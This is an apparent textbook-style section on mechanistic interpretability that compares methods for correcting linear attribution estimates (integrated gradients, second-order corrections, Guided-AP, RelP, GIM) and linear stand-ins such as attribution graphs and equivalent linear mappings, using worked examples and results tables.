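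## Corrections and linear stand-ins for the whole network

When a linear estimate is poor, researchers can correct it to bring it closer to the effect of the real intervention, or they can replace the network with an exactly linear model and study that instead. A corrected estimate can easily be checked against activation patching, which gives the right answer. A linear stand-in is harder to judge because it can reproduce the network's output on one prompt but respond differently from the network when something changes.

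### Integrated gradients

The true effect of a patch is the metric's average slope along the step, and integrated gradients estimates this average by computing the gradient at several points between the base and source values:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla M(a + t_k\delta)\cdot\delta$$

The first equality holds for any smooth metric, so the only error comes from using a finite number of points $S$.

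The drawback is that each component needs its own set of gradients, because matching a patch of a single component means changing only that component's activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points per head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days for one task. Activation patching needs only 1,024 forward passes for the same heads, so integrated gradients in this form saves no time.

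Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, moves the whole input at once, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of components. The standard version interpolates between the token embeddings of the two prompts, runs the network at each point and averages the gradients for all edges. However, the scores no longer measure the effect of changing one component at a time. In the earlier example $f(x, y) = xy$, with both inputs moving from 0 to 1, changing either input alone leaves the output at 0. Along the joint path, each input has an average slope of ½, so EAP-IG gives each input half of the joint effect.

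### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang's correction stays at the base point and adds the curvature term that attribution patching drops:

$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{HVP}} = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

For an activation with 768 entries, $H$ has about 590,000 entries, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP). Differentiating the single number $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ with respect to $a$ gives this product directly, with one extra backward pass.

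The curvature at the base point can be misleading when the step is long. A multi-step version therefore applies the correction repeatedly:

1. Divide the step into $K$ equal parts, $s = \delta/K$.
2. Set the activation to the start of the first part, run the network forward and compute the gradient $g$.
3. Differentiate $g \cdot s$ to get $Hs$ at that point.
4. Add $g \cdot s + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s \cdot Hs$ to a running total.
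5. Move to the start of the next part and repeat until the activation has covered the whole step.

Each part has a remainder proportional to $1/K^3$, and there are $K$ parts, so the bound on the total error becomes $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(6K^2)$. Using five parts reduces the bound by a factor of 25.

The logistic function from −5 to 0 shows how these methods compare on a curve that starts out flat. The true change over that interval is 0.493.

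| Method | Backward passes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear estimate | 1 | 0.033 |
| One-step correction | 2 | 0.115 |
| Integrated gradients, two midpoints | 2 | 0.489 |
| Integrated gradients, five midpoints | 5 | 0.494 |
| Five-step correction | 10 | 0.489 |

On this curve, looking further along the step helps much more than measuring the starting point more precisely.

Zhang and Wang tested the methods on real networks and again measured the error for the five heads with the largest true effects (the top-five error). The results in the last column use ten gradients per head.

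| Model and task | Plain | One-step | Five-step | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
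| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | |

The correction works very well on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubles the error, because the curvature at the base point doesn't stay constant over the whole patch. Five steps bring the error back down, but only to slightly below that of the plain estimate.

Across the 14 combinations of model and task in Zhang and Wang's table, the one-step correction reduces the top-five error for attention heads by a median of 26%. They write that it reduces this error by 72–90%, but only Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than has a reduction that large, from 7.4% to 0.6%. The 72–90% range matches a different measure, the median over all heads and prompts, which mostly reflects heads with small effects.

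Their comparison with integrated gradients also needs care. They report that on the John and Mary task in Pythia-410M, the five-step correction has a lower error than integrated gradients with 35 points (18.0% against 18.5%) and uses less than a third of the compute. But integrated gradients with ten points has an error of 17.3%, lower than both, and uses the same compute as the five-step correction. On nine tasks with equal compute, the two methods tied on seven and the correction did better on two.

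The correction improves some rankings. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small moves up from 27th to 12th after one step, although its estimated effect is still only about half the true effect. On the Greater-Than task in the same model, the method finds 70% of the true top five heads without the correction, 73% with one step and 83% with five.

### What the correction costs

If we correct each head separately, the one-step method takes two backward passes per head. As with integrated gradients, activation patching would then take less compute. The correction saves time only if it corrects many components at once.

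Zhang and Wang describe such a shortcut. They compute $H\delta$ once for all components and take each component's share of the product. For component $i$, this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top (H\delta)_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

Only the first term on the right comes from patching component $i$ alone. The sum contains its interactions with every other component. In the $xy$ example, the shortcut gives each input an effect of ½, as EAP-IG does. The paper calls integrated gradients with ten points infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B, and the five-step correction uses as many backward passes per head. The results for large models therefore presumably rely on batching of this kind. If so, how well they describe individual patches depends on the size of the interactions.

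A researcher can also save compute by correcting only the components with a high reliability score. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. But in a broader test, the recommended threshold of 0.3 reduced the median error by only 10% in Pythia-410M, 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% in Gemma-2-2B, far less than correcting every component did.

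### Why factual recall barely improves

The results for factual recall are puzzling because integrated gradients should approach the true effect as the number of points grows. With ten points, the error in Pythia-410M is still 64%, compared with 69% for the plain estimate. Zhang and Wang don't explain this result.

One possible cause is a jump in the metric so sharp that all the sampled points miss it, but the jump would have to be extreme. For the two-plateau curve in the previous section, ten midpoints give an estimate of 0.998, against a true change of 1. They miss the jump completely only when it is about ten times as steep. Jumps like that should also produce large overestimates whenever a point lands on one. The five-step correction and integrated gradients sample different points, yet their errors differ by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on the three factual tasks where the paper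 reports both.

This close agreement suggests that both methods estimate roughly the same quantity, and that it isn't quite the one the activation patching experiment measured. Low numerical precision could cause this mismatch, and so could patching different token positions in each calculation. The Pythia-410M result on the John and Mary task also suggests a mismatch, because going from 10 to 35 points should have reduced the error but didn't. Running integrated gradients with hundreds of points on a few heads would be a useful check, because curvature couldn't explain an error that stayed above 50%.

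The choice of prompts may matter too. For the factual tasks in the table, the researchers replaced one token with a random one. In a separate test, they swapped one landmark for another, so that "The Eiffel Tower is located in" became "The Colosseum is located in". The one-step correction reduced the average absolute error across all heads in that test by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M. These figures aren't directly comparable with the top-five error, but they suggest that the correction can work for factual recall.

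### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a correction that doesn't use curvature. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a few components exactly, sees how far off the linear estimates were, and adjusts the remaining estimates accordingly. For the neurons in one MLP layer on a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Compute the linear estimate for every neuron.
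2. Sort the neurons into eight groups by the size of their estimates, and patch a small random sample from each group.
3. Find the median error in the sample and add it to the estimate of every neuron that hasn't been patched.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the neurons with the largest estimates.

The shift helps when most errors have the same sign. Suppose five neurons have errors of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, −0.01 and 0.90. The median is 0.04, and adding it to all five estimates reduces the total absolute error from 1.03 to 0.93. The one large error raises the mean to 0.20, and adding the mean instead would increase the total to 1.40. Exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates are meant to deal with such outliers.

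The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the error increased in eight of nine settings.

With 256 exact patches per layer, Guided-AP had a lower average error than a baseline that used the same running time to patch more of the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, the error was 17% lower on the John and Mary task, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual recall. The reductions were 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma-2-9B. Guided-AP adds the same number to the estimate for every unpatched neuron, which can't change the order of those neurons, so it improves the sizes of the estimates more than the ranking.

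Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured the errors for attention heads on some calibration prompts and used them to correct the estimate of each head's average effect on new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error in the averages by 75–79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact patches on the new prompts. Using the effects measured on the calibration prompts as the estimates was 6 to 15 times worse, so the errors were evidently easier to predict from a few examples than the whole effects.

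However, the learned correction increased the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the John and Mary task. Calibration patched only the heads with large estimates on each prompt, and the errors measured there may not match the same heads' errors on other prompts. Where the method helps, it takes 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much work as calibration required. For shorter analyses, the researchers project that patching the heads with the largest estimates would be the better choice.

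### RelP

Other corrections change the backward pass but use about as much compute as attribution patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces attribution patching's gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP is an older method for explaining a network's output. It passes shares of the output back through the layers, using rules designed to keep their total the same.

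If $\rho$ is the LRP coefficient for an activation in the base run, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{RelP}} = \rho \cdot \delta$$

which has the same form as attribution patching. The coefficient comes from the following rules.

| Step | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Freeze the normalisation scale |
| GELU or SiLU | Write the function as $z$ times a factor, and freeze the factor |
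| Matrix multiplication | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Product in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient |
| Attention | Freeze the attention weights (not applied in the experiments) |

For GELU, which equals $z\,\Phi(z)$, the rule replaces the slope at $z$ with $\Phi(z)$. This is the average slope between 0 and $z$, so it gives the exact effect of setting the pre-activation to zero. For other changes to the pre-activation, it is an approximation.

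| Step in $z$ | True change | Ordinary gradient | RelP rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.75 → 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 2 → −3 | −1.96 | −5.43 | −4.89 |
| −3 → 2 | 1.96 | −0.06 | 0.01 |

The rule helps most at the bottom of GELU's dip, where the ordinary slope is zero, and barely helps a neuron that starts far out on the flat tail.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 John and Mary prompts in eight models. They measured the Pearson correlation between activation patching results and the estimates from attribution patching and RelP. Each cell shows the correlation for attribution patching first and RelP second.

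| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP was better in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and component, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The gains are large where Nanda had found the linear estimate weakest, in the residual stream and the first MLP layer. But a single badly estimated layer can greatly lower a correlation, so the increase from 0.20 to 0.99 doesn't mean all the MLP estimates were poor before. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are still modest.

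The improvement for the residual stream seems to fit Nanda's view that LayerNorm is the main problem, although removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small didn't improve the estimates. The RelP experiments can't settle this because they apply the rules for normalisation and GELU together. Applying each rule alone would show which matters.

### GIM

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) also uses a single backward pass, but Edin and colleagues designed it to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together. Like RelP, it freezes the normalisation scale. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations, including queries with keys and attention weights with values. In the backward pass, it recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2, dividing the scores by 2 before applying the softmax. This spreads the weights more evenly, so the softmax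 is less saturated.

The earlier example of two keys that share a head's attention shows the effect of temperature. The scores are 5, 5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. We lower one or both of the high scores to 0.

| Change | True effect | Ordinary gradient | Temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one score | −0.003 | −0.008 | −0.047 |
| Lower both scores | −0.330 | −0.017 | −0.095 |

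The estimate for the joint change improves from 5% to 29% of the true effect, but the estimate for a single score, which was already too large, becomes much worse.

The halving rule has a similar limitation, since it works well for removing something entirely but poorly for a small change between matched prompts. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input $X = 3$ feeds both a query $4X$ and a key $5X$, whose product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180, while the ordinary gradient predicts 360, so halving it gives the right answer. But if a patch only lowers $X$ from 3 to 2.7, the product falls by 34.2, while the ordinary gradient predicts 36 and the halved gradient predicts 18. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is also too coarse when a component feeds mostly into one of the two factors.

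### Good circuits from poor estimates

GIM finds circuits very well but estimates the effects of individual heads badly. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that GIM had a top-five error of 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for ordinary attribution patching. GIM also found fewer of the five most important heads (75%, compared with 88%).

Edin and colleagues used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whole circuits. It keeps the edges with the highest scores, replaces the others with their source-run values, and measures the share of the model's original performance that remains. The main score averages this share over circuits of different sizes. Edge attribution patching scored 0.93 on average, EAP-IG 1.56, and GIM 2.13.

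The two tests use different interventions. When one head is patched, the rest of the network can compensate, so a redundant head has a small effect. Testing a circuit replaces many edges at once, including the ones that would have compensated. A method that gives redundant components high scores therefore makes errors in the first test but keeps useful edges in the second.

The results for exact edge patching support this explanation. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, ranking edges by their exact individual effects gave a score of 0.85, while GIM reached 2.47. GIM can't have scored higher by estimating the individual effects better, because exact patching measured them directly.

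A faithful copy of the model would score 1 on the benchmark, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more faithful circuit. An average above 1 means that the circuits gave the right answer a larger advantage than the full model did, which is possible if they leave out edges that work against that answer. On the benchmark's other measure, which penalises any departure from the full model's performance, GIM was about as good as EAP-IG.

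More accurate individual estimates can still help. In Zhang and Wang's tests on the same benchmark, the five-step correction beat edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six settings. GIM's main score was about equal to the correction's in one of the six settings and higher in the other five.

The softmax temperature may also contribute less to GIM's success than the method's other two changes. In a related test, Edin and colleagues used GIM to rank the words in a prompt, removed the top-ranked ones and measured how much the model's answer changed. For yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2-2B, the full method scored 0.59. The score fell to 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without the frozen scale and 0.09 without halving.

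### Attribution graphs

The methods so far try to predict what the original network would do. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead built a substitute in which researchers can calculate direct effects exactly. They call it a local replacement model, because they construct it anew for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and freeze its attention weights and normalisation scales at the values from that run.
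2. Replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones.
3. At every layer and position, add a constant error term equal to the original MLP's output minus the transcoder's output.

With these error terms, the substitute reproduces every residual stream vector and logit of the original run. Between two features, everything is now linear. If $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, the pre-activation of a later feature $k$ is

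$$z_k = \sum_i f_i\, w_{ik} + \text{contributions from embeddings, errors and biases}$$

The weight $w_{ik}$ sums the contributions of all paths from feature $i$ to feature $k$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. An attribution graph shows the terms $f_i w_{ik}$ as edges between features and omits the least important ones. The features still have thresholds, so the substitute is linear only while the same features stay active.

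The error terms guarantee a perfect match on the original prompt, however poor the transcoder is. Suppose an MLP outputs 1.0 and the transcoder outputs 0.8, so the error term is 0.2. After an intervention, the MLP might output 2.0 and the transcoder 1.1. The error term stays at 0.2, so the substitute would give 1.3 rather than 2.0. Without error terms or frozen attention, the largest transcoder-based model gave the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the prompts tested.

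Researchers therefore have to test a graph by strengthening or weakening a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a route from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

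This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. It is weaker evidence about the numbers on the graph's edges, because a large intervention can change the answer even if the graph's effect sizes are wrong. In more systematic tests, the substitute's predictions were better for layers soon after the change than for later ones, as we would expect if errors build up from layer to layer.

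### Equivalent linear mappings

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, goes further and turns the whole network into a set of matrices for one prompt, with no transcoder and no additional training. The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear step inside the network multiplies something by a factor that depends on the input. RMSNorm multiplies the stream by $1/\rho$, SiLU multiplies $z$ by a logistic function of $z$, and attention multiplies values by attention weights. Freezing these factors at their values for the prompt leaves only linear steps. In models without bias terms, the final vector $y$ before the unembedding is then

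$$y = \sum_j D_j\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the embedding of token $j$ and $D_j$ is a matrix computed for that prompt. Golden applied the method to open models from several families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and reproduced their outputs almost to the limit of numerical precision. The matrices have most of their effect along a small number of directions, and many of the strongest correspond to words related to the predicted token.

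A linear map that matches the network exactly at one input may be wrong at others, because many linear maps give the same output at that input. For example, if the input (1, 2) gives an output of 6, the weights (6, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2) all reproduce it, but for the input (2, 2) they give 12, 6 and 8. Golden's choice of what to freeze selects one map, but doesn't guarantee that it predicts how the network responds when the input changes.

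A single SiLU shows the problem. At $z = 2$, the frozen factor is 0.881 and the output is 1.762.

| New $z$ | True change | Ordinary gradient | Frozen factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.088 |
| −3 | −1.90 | −5.45 | −4.40 |

The frozen factor reproduces the output at $z = 2$ exactly, but it underestimates the effect of a small change in $z$ by about 20%. Making the change smaller doesn't remove the error, because the factor isn't the slope of SiLU at that point. The ordinary gradient gives the right response to very small changes, but multiplying it by $z$ gives 2.18 instead of the true output, 1.762.

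A linear map that is wrong for very small changes can still be useful for larger ones. RelP treats normalisation and activation functions in much the same way, and its estimates often agree with activation patching results better than ordinary gradients do. Even if a map reconstructs the original output exactly, its estimates still need to be compared with activation patching.
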